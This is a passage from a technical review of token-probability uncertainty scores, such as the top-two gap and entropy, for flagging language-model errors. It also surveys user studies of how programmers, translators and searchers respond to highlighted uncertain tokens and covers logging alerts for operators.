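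The definition of a changed answer also limits what the result shows. The paper's formula counts a trace as a failure only if the answer is wrong with the planted error and right without it. All other traces with a planted error form the comparison group, including those where the model was wrong both times. The instruction-tuned models solved less than a third of the clean problems, so most answers in that group were probably wrong too. The paper also calls this group "recovered", which suggests that it contains only right answers. An AUROC near 0.5 on this task therefore does not show how well the gap would predict wrong answers in general.

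The outputs were also short. Without thinking mode, Qwen3-4B wrote an average of 18 tokens after a planted error. Even so, the experiment illustrates a basic limit of gap monitoring. The gap reflects uncertainty about the next token, not about the number the model started from. Once a wrong number is in the context, the next step can be as easy to predict as it would be with the right one. For example, multiplying 97 by 3 involves no more uncertainty than multiplying 96 by 3.

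### Longer answers are more often wrong

Wrong answers to reasoning problems tend to be longer than right ones, so any score that changes with length will appear to predict errors. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters for three recent models: Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Magistral 1.1. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of four sets, which covered general knowledge, olympiad mathematics, graduate-level subjects and trivia. It answered every question three times.

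The number of tokens alone had an AUROC of 0.686, as good as most of the uncertainty scores. To remove the effect of length, the researchers sorted the responses from each model and question set into ten groups of similar length, computed the AUROC within each group and averaged the ten values. The AUROC for length then fell to 0.524. It stayed slightly above 0.5 presumably because the responses within a group still differ a little in length.

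| Score | AUROC | AUROC at similar length |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Highest token entropy | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Mean log probability | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Self-certainty | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| U-Lens | 0.71 | 0.69 |

The highest entropy lost more than the mean entropy, which fits the earlier point about minimum rules in long texts. The study did not include the top-two gap. The gap's mean would probably hold up about as well as the mean entropy, and its minimum would probably lose more, but this would need testing.

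U-Lens, the paper's own method, multiplies the mean entropy by a second score computed from the model's internal activations. This score measures how closely the activations at the end of the model's reasoning match directions associated with words that express doubt, such as words for ambiguity or missing information. U-Lens needs access to the activations but no labelled answers.

In the same study, the local-window method of Fu and colleagues held up better, falling only from 0.68 to 0.66. Mallappa, however, found that the lowest-window rule was no better than guessing once length was taken into account. The results may differ because Mallappa compared right and wrong traces for the same problem, while Braun and colleagues compared answers to different questions, which Zhou and colleagues found easier for token scores. Mallappa's and Braun's studies also used different models, so other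 explanations are possible.

Thoria and colleagues removed the text after the final answer, which only partly controls for length. The reasoning before the answer keeps its original length, and longer reasoning can still affect the maximum of a score. Comparing responses within groups of similar length is a stricter test.

An operator can use length as a signal. If long answers in a service are more often wrong, flagging them catches errors using only a token count. But an operator who credits the probability gap for this may not expect the score to fail when answer lengths change, as they can after a new instruction to answer briefly or a lower limit on reasoning tokens. Before adopting a gap score, it is worth checking whether it predicts errors better than a token count on the same labelled answers.

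### Code and tool calls

A program can fail because of a single token, such as `<` in place of `<=`. *Code Is More Than Text* (2026) calls this token fragility and argues that a score for code should focus on the few most uncertain tokens. The simplest version of this score is the highest token entropy in the program. A second version uses several of the highest entropies, so that one spike has less influence. The drawback, described earlier for variable names, is that the most uncertain token may be a harmless choice between `total` and `result`.

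Researchers can label code more objectively than prose because they can run it against tests. *Functional Entropy* reports the margin as a separate score for predicting whether Java programs work. The programming problems come from MultiPL-E, a benchmark of coding tasks translated into many programming languages.

| Model | AUROC of the margin |
|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 0.525 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.596 |
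| Gemini Flash-Lite | 0.601 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.553 |
| GPT-4o | 0.640 |

The margin's average is 0.58. Other scores from the same probabilities did better. The lowest token probability reached 0.705 with Gemini Flash-Lite, about 0.10 higher than the margin, and a score based on the least certain token's entropy stayed between 0.63 and 0.67 for all five models. Both scores depend on a single doubtful token, so their better results fit the fragility argument. The best sampling methods, which generate several programs and have a language model judge whether they do the same thing, reached about 0.70 with Gemini Flash-Lite and GPT-4o mini.

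These values are low for every kind of score. Most methods reached between 0.55 and 0.70 on Java and did better on Python, so results from Python may not carry over to monitoring code in less common languages.

Thoria and colleagues' results on LiveCodeBench, a programming set, reveal little about the gap itself because their classifier combined it with other scores. Of the four models they analysed on this set, two showed the committed pattern and two showed the persistent one. For GPT-OSS-20B, the classifier's precision-recall area was 0.669 using the first 256 tokens and 0.636 using the full trace. The models were reasoning step by step, so those first tokens probably came before most of the code. If so, the classifier was predicting from the model's approach to the problem or the problem's difficulty, rather than from doubt about particular lines.

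A system can also respond to an uncertain program by generating a new one instead of sending the program to a person. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) uses a high uncertainty score to trigger this regeneration. The score then has to identify programs that are likely to fail, which partly means identifying hard tasks. Choosing between the old program and the new one requires comparing answers to the same question, and token scores did this badly in mathematics and science. Where tests exist, running them on both programs is a much better way to choose, so the probability gap is mainly useful for code that has no tests yet.

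Small mistakes can also have serious consequences when a model acts as an agent by calling other software, for example to transfer 5,000 dollars to a supplier. None of the studies in this section measures the top-two gap on these tool calls, so any advice about them is extrapolation.

The format of a tool call makes the average gap especially misleading. Brackets, quotation marks and field names follow a fixed pattern, so most tokens should have gaps close to 1. An error is more likely to be in the choice of tool or in a value, such as an amount or an account. One doubtful digit in an amount would barely lower the average. A monitor should score each value separately and compare its gaps with the usual gaps for that field.

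Even then, the gap would miss wrong values that the agent copies from an earlier step. If a previous step misread the invoice as 50,000 dollars, the agent can copy that amount with a wide gap at every digit. The planted errors in *The Knowing-Saying Gap* are the closest test of this, and the gap was nearly uninformative there. For actions that are hard to undo, such as payments and deletions, it is safer to require a person's approval regardless of the gap.

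## Showing uncertainty to reviewers and operators

When a gap falls below the threshold, the monitor has to alert a person, and the form of the alert affects what that person checks. Researchers have tested highlights on programmers, translators and people using a search tool. The highlights helped some people find errors, but others ignored them. None of these experiments used the top-two gap, so they are better evidence of how people react to flags than of whether the gap would put flags in the right places.

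### Forms a flag can take

In the invented sentence from earlier, "The town library opened in 1937 and quickly became very popular", the year is wrong and "quickly" is harmless, but both have narrow gaps. A monitor could show these gaps in several ways. The last row of the table is about an action, so it uses a payment instead of the sentence.

| Form | What the reviewer sees | What the reviewer can do |
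|---|---|---|
| Coloured tokens | "1937" and "quickly" in yellow | check the words, edit them or clear the colour |
| List of alternatives | "1931" in a small box under "1937" | choose the alternative or type something else |
| Marked line or field | a mark beside the sentence, or beside a "year opened" field | compare it with a source, then confirm or correct it |
| Score on the whole answer | "low confidence" above the text | read everything, ask for a new answer or discard it |
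| Review queue | a list of answers, narrowest gap first | approve, correct or reject each answer |
| Pause before an action | a payment on hold, with the amount marked | approve, change or cancel it |

Coloured tokens show exactly where the narrow gaps are, but a harmless choice between synonyms can get the same colour as a wrong year, so reviewers need a quick way to dismiss highlights. For *QE4PE*, a study of professional translators, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) built an editor that removes a word's highlight when the translator edits it and has a button to clear all the highlights in a segment.

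A list of alternatives takes little extra work, because interfaces such as OpenAI's can already return the leading candidates at each position. The display has to turn tokens back into words, since the raw candidates for the near-tie between Marburg and Marseille described earlier would be "burg" and "seille". The list could also mislead when neither candidate is right, since a reviewer choosing between 1937 and 1931 may not think of 1913. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, showed programmers a mock-up with alternative tokens. The programmers saw little use for it because they could retype a token faster than they could pick one from a list. They would have preferred alternatives for whole lines or blocks.

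Marking a field works well for forms and invoices, where the reviewer can compare one value with one document. In running text, marking a line causes less clutter than colouring tokens, but the reviewer has to work out which word is in doubt.

A single score for the whole answer doesn't show where the uncertainty is. When Vasconcelos and colleagues showed programmers a mock-up with such a score, most reacted badly. They saw no practical difference between 80% and 90%, since they would have to debug the code either way, and one said that a low score would make them discard all the code and start again.

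Reviewers see the answer outside its original setting, so the review queue has to include the question and any documents the model used. The operator also has to decide whether the customer waits for the review or gets the answer first.

A pause holds back an agent's action until someone approves it. It needs a rule for when nobody responds, and for a payment the safe rule is to cancel. (For actions that are hard to undo, the pause should not depend on the gap, for the reasons in the previous section.)

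### What to store with each flag

The reviewer needs to see very little of what the monitor knows. The operator, who sets the threshold and has to defend it, needs a full record of each alert:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Passage | "The town library opened in **1937**" |
| Two leading candidates | 1937 (0.45), 1931 (0.25) |
| Written token | 1937, ranked first |
| Top-two gap | 0.20 |
| Threshold | flag below 0.25, on any single token |
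| Model version | exact model name, prompt version, temperature |
| Outcome of review | wrong, changed to 1931 |

The record includes the threshold because the operator will change it, and reviewers can't interpret an old flag without knowing the threshold used at the time. It also includes the rule, because a threshold of 0.25 on a single token is very different from 0.25 on an average. The token the model output needs its own field because, under sampling, it may not be one of the two most probable tokens.

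The outcome of the review is the hardest log field to get right. If the software only logs whether the reviewer edited the text, a reviewer who checked a flagged year and found it correct looks the same as one who never looked. An edit is also weak evidence of an error, since a reviewer may replace "quickly" with "soon" as a matter of taste. It is better to ask the reviewer for an explicit verdict, such as "correct", "wrong" or "could not tell", and to log separately whether they opened the flag.

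With these fields, an operator can calculate how many flags mark real errors and how often the runner-up was the right answer. If the runner-up is rarely right, the list of alternatives isn't worth showing. The random sample of unflagged answers needs the same record, marked as unflagged, so the operator can compare the two groups.

### Highlighting improbable tokens in code

When Vasconcelos and colleagues began their study, OpenAI's online playground already let users colour tokens by their probability, but the researchers knew of no experiment on whether this helps. They recruited 30 employees of a large technology company, all of whom had used Python. OpenAI's Codex model had written a program containing errors for each of three short tasks. Participants had ten minutes per task to correct the code and could run unit tests (small automatic checks of whether a program gives the right results).

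Each participant saw one program without highlights, one with highlights on the tokens to which Codex had assigned a low probability, and one with highlights on the tokens that programmers were most likely to edit. To identify the tokens likely to be edited, the researchers first had nine other people correct the programs, six per task. A token's edit probability was the share of the six who changed it, deleted it or turned it into a comment. The paper calls this an edit model, but it is a tally of edits to these programs and cannot score new code.

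The edit condition highlighted every token that at least four of the six people had edited, a cutoff of about 66%. The researchers then chose the cutoff for improbable tokens so that both methods would highlight about the same amount of text, 203 characters in one and 205 in the other. This second cutoff is a probability of 0.694 in the full paper and 71% in an earlier short version by Vasconcelos and colleagues. Because the researchers chose it only to equalize the amount of highlighting, neither figure indicates how improbable a token must be before it is likely to be wrong.

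| | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Tokens likely to be edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (minutes) | 9.27 | 9.61 | 8.59 |
| Share who ran out of time | 70% | 70% | 44% |
| Unit tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Usefulness of highlights (1 to 7) | – | 2.93 | 3.92 |

Highlighting improbable tokens gave no measurable benefit over plain code. Participants took about 10% less time with the edit highlights than with the improbability highlights, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.003). The 7% saving over plain code is less certain (p = 0.066). The ten-minute limit may have hidden part of this saving, because many people without highlights were still working when time ran out. The differences in unit tests passed could be due to chance.

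The main reason for the difference is that the two kinds of highlighting marked different tokens. In the first task, Codex had written `end` as a keyword and left `true` and `false` in lowercase. These are errors in Python but correct in Ruby, which the program resembles. The improbability highlights missed these tokens, probably because the model gave them high probabilities after starting in Ruby. The edit highlights marked them all.

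In the second task, the only mistake the tests could detect was a stray "0" that the program added to every result. The edit highlights marked only this character, while the improbability highlights marked `class`, `if`, `else` and `return`, which were all correct. A program can continue in many ways at such points, so the probability of any one token is low. In the third task, the improbability highlights marked one of two errors but also a comment.

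The editing records confirm that improbability was a weak signal of which tokens needed changes. Participants who saw no highlights edited 21% of all tokens, 23% of the tokens that the improbability method would have marked, and 47% of those that the edit method would have marked.

This comparison favours the edit highlights, because they came from people who had already corrected the same programs. A general edit model would have to predict edits to code that nobody has corrected, and would probably be less accurate. Most of the edit highlights were also in the first task, so participants saw much less highlighting in the other two, which may have helped by itself.

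The top-two gap would probably have similar problems, since it is likely to be wide at a Ruby keyword in the middle of Ruby code.

### Colours and numbers

After the tasks, Vasconcelos and colleagues asked the programmers about other designs. Almost all disliked a version that showed exact probabilities when the cursor was over a highlight, because they didn't know how to interpret the numbers and had no time to work it out. Several liked darker and lighter shades, which would help them see where to start in a long program. Many did not want the highlights to update while they typed. They asked for a sensitivity control and an explanation of each highlight. One participant complained that a highlight didn't show whether to delete the code, add to it or rewrite the whole line.

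Koohestani, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2025), in *Does In-IDE Calibration of Large Language Models work at Scale?*, studied the same question with a larger group, focusing on coding assistants inside integrated development environments (IDEs), the programs in which developers write code. Three professional designers proposed ways to show reliability, and five developers discussed them in interviews. The developers preferred marks that covered several lines and wanted reasons more than numbers. All five thought it very important that users could set the threshold themselves.

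The researchers then showed two mock-ups to 153 professional developers. One coloured the doubtful lines of generated code yellow. The other put a yellow signal on an autocompletion, the short suggestion that appears while someone types, and explained the signal when the cursor was over it. The coloured lines got 76 votes and the autocompletion signal got 55, while 17 people rejected both. The developers were not especially keen on either design, giving each a median usefulness rating of 3 out of 5.

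The paper concludes that developers prefer colour to numbers, but the survey can't show this because both mock-ups used colour. The conclusion therefore depends on the five interviews, although the earlier reactions to exact probabilities do support it. In both studies, people judged pictures of a feature they had not used in their own work.

For a review monitor, a sensible compromise is to show the reviewer two or three shades and keep the numerical gap in the alert record. Many people would misread a gap of 0.20 on screen as a 20% chance that the word is right.

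### Scores for whole suggestions and answers

Koohestani and colleagues also tested whether a confidence score could predict what developers do with a suggestion. They analysed over 24 million Java, Python and Kotlin suggestions from one model with 4 billion parameters, collected on about 760,000 devices in the first half of 2025. The score was the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which ranks suggestions in the same order as the mean log probability. Developers accepted 26% of the suggestions.

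The raw scores were far too high, with a calibration error of 0.301. The researchers corrected them with Platt scaling, which uses an S-shaped curve to convert each score into a probability. They fitted the curve on about 20,000 separate code examples, and it reduced the calibration error on the real suggestions to 0.092.

The corrected score was still of little use for prediction. The study measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for an accepted suggestion and 0 for a rejected one. Lower is better. A program that ignores the code and predicts 26% every time gets

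$$0.26 \times 0.74 \approx 0.192$$

The calibrated confidence got 0.195, which is slightly worse, and the raw confidence got 0.300. Separate curves for each language made no consistent difference.

Curves that kept adapting to each developer did a little better, with Brier scores on average 2% lower than those of a program that always predicts the average acceptance rate. The result varied so much between developers (standard deviation 11 percentage points) that the personal curve was probably worse than that simple prediction for many of them. Adapting to each developer's separate projects made predictions worse where there was little data. In the abstract for a July 2026 conference talk, Koohestani and colleagues conclude that a general calibrator does not consistently make confidence more useful, and that personal ones can help when there is enough data.

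The study measured whether developers accepted code, not whether the code was correct. A developer may reject working code because they had another solution in mind, or accept faulty code and repair it later. The study is therefore strong evidence that average token probability is a poor guide to what developers want, but weaker evidence about whether it can find bugs. Its measures also don't isolate how well average token probability ranks suggestions, which is what matters for sorting a review queue.

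A case from customer support is more encouraging. According to ZenML's *LLMOps database*, the payroll software company Gusto scored its support system's answers by sequence log probability in 2024. In the most confident group, 76% of the answers were accurate, compared with 45% in the least confident group. The score can therefore help reviewers decide which answers to read first, but 24% of the most confident answers were still wrong and would mislead customers if sent without review. A sequence score can also partly reflect the length of the answer, and the token probability gap might rank the same answers differently.

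### When a highlight leads to a check

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, found a much larger benefit from highlights. Participants decided which of two cars had more cargo space for its length. In a first experiment without highlights, 90 people used either an ordinary search engine or a tool built on a language model. The two groups did about equally well on easy comparisons. In the last comparison, the model tended to report far too little cargo space for one car. Only 47% of its users chose correctly, compared with 93% of those using the search engine, yet both groups rated their tools equally reliable.

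All 120 participants in the second experiment used a language model. For some, the tool coloured a measurement red if its token had a probability of 50% or less and green otherwise. (For a number such as 47.2, it used only the probability of "47".) Others saw only the red marks, and a control group saw plain text. On the hard comparison, 26% of the control group chose correctly, compared with 58% of those who saw both colours and 53% of those who saw only red.

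The highlights worked because they led more people to ask follow-up questions. Among participants whose first query asked for the full comparison, 15 of 31 with highlights asked a meaningful follow-up question when the answer was wrong, and 5 of 24 did when it was right. Without highlights, 2 of 19 did in each case.

The conditions were close to ideal for a monitor. The researchers put the correct measurements into the model's instructions for every query except the first in the hard comparison. As a result, wrong numbers tended to appear in red and right ones in green, and anyone who asked again was likely to get the right answer. The experiment shows that people can use an accurate flag when checking is easy, but not how often token probabilities would produce one. Even under these conditions, more than 40% of the people who saw highlights chose the wrong car.

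Differences from the programming study help explain the opposite results. Spatharioti and colleagues coloured only numbers, a version of the factual span rule, so harmless choices of wording got no colour. A participant could check a number with one more query, while a programmer looking at a coloured `return` had nothing obvious to check.

Professional translators had to judge marks on all kinds of words. In the main part of the study by Sarti and colleagues, 24 translators corrected machine translations of medical abstracts and social media posts, half of them from English into Italian and half into Dutch. The researchers compared plain text with three kinds of highlights:

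- words that at least two of three other translators had changed;
- errors predicted by XCOMET, a model that had learned from human ratings of translations;
- words about which the translation model was uncertain.

Uncertainty was measured as the variation in each token's log probability across ten runs of the translation model, each with random parts of the model switched off (Monte Carlo dropout).

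No kind of highlight made the translators consistently faster. Two thirds of those who saw highlights worked more slowly on medical abstracts than they did on text without highlights, some by half, and two thirds worked faster on social media posts. Sarti and colleagues suggest that highlights in the medical abstracts led translators to spend time checking terminology, while style errors in the posts were quick to fix.

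The researchers had planted 13 serious errors in the translations, for example by negating a statement or changing a number, and translators with highlights corrected 16% to 20% more of them than those without. Of the three methods, only the uncertainty method marked all 13. This probably overstates how well it would catch a model's own mistakes, because the model did not generate the planted words and would not be expected to give them high probability.

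Most of the translators didn't notice the benefit, and in the questionnaire they generally said the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. They rated the highlights based on other translators' changes barely higher than the automatic ones, so more accurate highlights may not be enough to make reviewers like them.

### Flags that people ignore

Alert fatigue is when people stop taking warnings seriously because most of them are false. A review monitor can cause this because errors are often rare. In the earlier example with an error rate of 5%, 84% of the flags were false alarms.

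One programmer in the study by Vasconcelos and colleagues recalled seeing an improbability highlight on every second or third line and ignoring all of them. Consistent with this, participants edited 26% of the tokens marked in that condition, compared with 23% of the same tokens when no colour was visible. People responded more to the edit highlights, which usually marked something worth changing. They edited 65% of those tokens when the colour was visible and 47% when it was not.

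Some translators found the highlights distracting because the marked words were often correct. Others found that the highlights missed errors, so they ignored the highlights and checked every sentence. Longer segments and segments with more highlighted text also took longer to edit, possibly because translators had to consider each mark.

These observations show that people ignore flags that seem unreliable, but they don't measure fatigue directly. That would require comparing how the same reviewers respond to early and late flags over weeks of work, which an operator can do from the alert records. If reviewers open fewer flags each week, or spend less time on each, they may be losing interest. A fall in the number of corrections is harder to interpret because the model may have improved. An operator can distinguish the two explanations by planting a few known errors, as Sarti and colleagues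 did, because the share of planted errors that reviewers correct should not fall when the model improves. The operator needs to remove the planted errors before anyone relies on the text.

The most direct remedy is to show fewer and better flags, for example by marking only names, dates and amounts.

### Trust in unmarked text

Reviewers may also make the opposite mistake of relying on the flags too much and treating everything else as correct. Several programmers told Vasconcelos and colleagues that they had taken a lack of highlighting as a sign that the code was right. This mistake is serious with a gap monitor, because the errors it misses include those the model is most confident about.

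Sarti and colleagues measured this effect in their translation study by checking how often translators who saw no highlights edited the places that highlights would have marked. The table shows the share of characters that translators edited, for the uncertainty-based highlights. The figures for unmarked text are calculated from the ratios in the paper.

| | Marked text, highlights hidden | Marked text, highlights visible | Unmarked text, highlights hidden | Unmarked text, highlights visible |
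|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Italian | 11% | 25% | 4% | 11% |
| English to Dutch | 22% | 20% | 12% | 8% |

The Dutch group edited marked text about as often whether or not the highlights were visible, but edited a third less of the unmarked text when they were. They may have trusted the words that weren't highlighted. The Italian group edited more of both the marked and unmarked text when the highlights were visible, as if the highlights had made them suspicious of the whole translation. Each figure comes from only three translators, and translators differ a great deal in how much they edit, so either pattern could reflect the individual translators rather than the highlights. Fewer edits are also not necessarily worse, since some edits are matters of taste.

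The programming study shows less sign of the problem. Participants left 87% of the unmarked tokens unchanged in the edit condition, compared with 79% of all tokens in plain code. But the 79% includes the tokens that most needed changes. Excluding them raises it to about 87%, by a rough calculation from the paper's averages, so participants seem to have edited the unmarked tokens about as often as they would have without highlights.

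Highlights also can't mark something that is missing. In the second programming task, the code failed in a special case that the unit tests didn't cover. Deleting the stray "0" was enough to pass the tests, and three of the nine people with edit highlights submitted the program without handling the special case. So did three of ten with improbability highlights and two of eleven with none. The three with edit highlights submitted theirs soonest, after 6.8 minutes on average, compared with 9.1 and 7.5 minutes in the other groups. They may have stopped looking once they had dealt with the only highlight, but three people are too few to be sure. A gap monitor has the same limit, because a sentence missing from a summary has no tokens and therefore no gap.

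Reviewers should know about these limits before they start. It would help to tell them how many errors the random sample found in unflagged answers, for example "about 2 in 100 unflagged answers are wrong". Green marks are riskier than no marks because they present the model's confidence as reassurance. Spatharioti and colleagues did not test what people do when a wrong number is marked green. Red marks alone brought most of the improvement in their experiment, so there is little reason to colour confident text.
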